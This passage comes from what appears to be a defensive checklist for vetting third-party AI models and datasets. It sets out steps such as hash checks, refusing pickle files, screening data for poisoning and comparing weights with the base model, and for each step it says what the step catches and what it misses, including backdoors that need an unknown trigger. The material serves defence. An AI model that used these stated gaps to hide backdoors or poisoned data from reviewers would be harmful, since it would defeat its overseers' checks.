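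| 2. Record the version and the hash of every file, and check any signature | Later changes and altered copies | Faults already in the files |
| 3. Refuse pickle files and Python loader code, read the chat template, and look for data after the last tensor | Hostile code and hidden instructions | Backdoors in the weights |
| 4. Load the files for the first time on a machine with no network or secrets | Loader flaws that scanners miss | Anything the model does later |
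| 5. Screen each dataset for repeated strings, passwords and private records, and have someone check a sample of labels | Crude poisoning, private material and common label errors | Planted examples that look ordinary |
| 6. Compare the model's weights and outputs with those of its base model, if available | Some backdoors added by fine-tuning | Backdoors in the base model, and subtle payloads |
| 7. Test the exact version that will ship, after any fine-tuning, merging or quantization | Faults that appear only after such changes | Backdoors that need an unknown trigger |
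| 8. Restrict data, tools and network access, and check each action before it runs | Theft, deletion and other harmful actions | Wrong answers and insecure code |
| 9. Keep logs, a list of components and an earlier version to return to | Faults that come to light after release | Harm done before anyone notices |

Planting and removing a backdoor is not one of the regular steps, because it can weaken the model and the team can't confirm that it worked. It makes most sense when the team has a specific reason to suspect the model and no other model meets its needs. In that case, the team should do it before step 7, so that the tests cover the repaired model.
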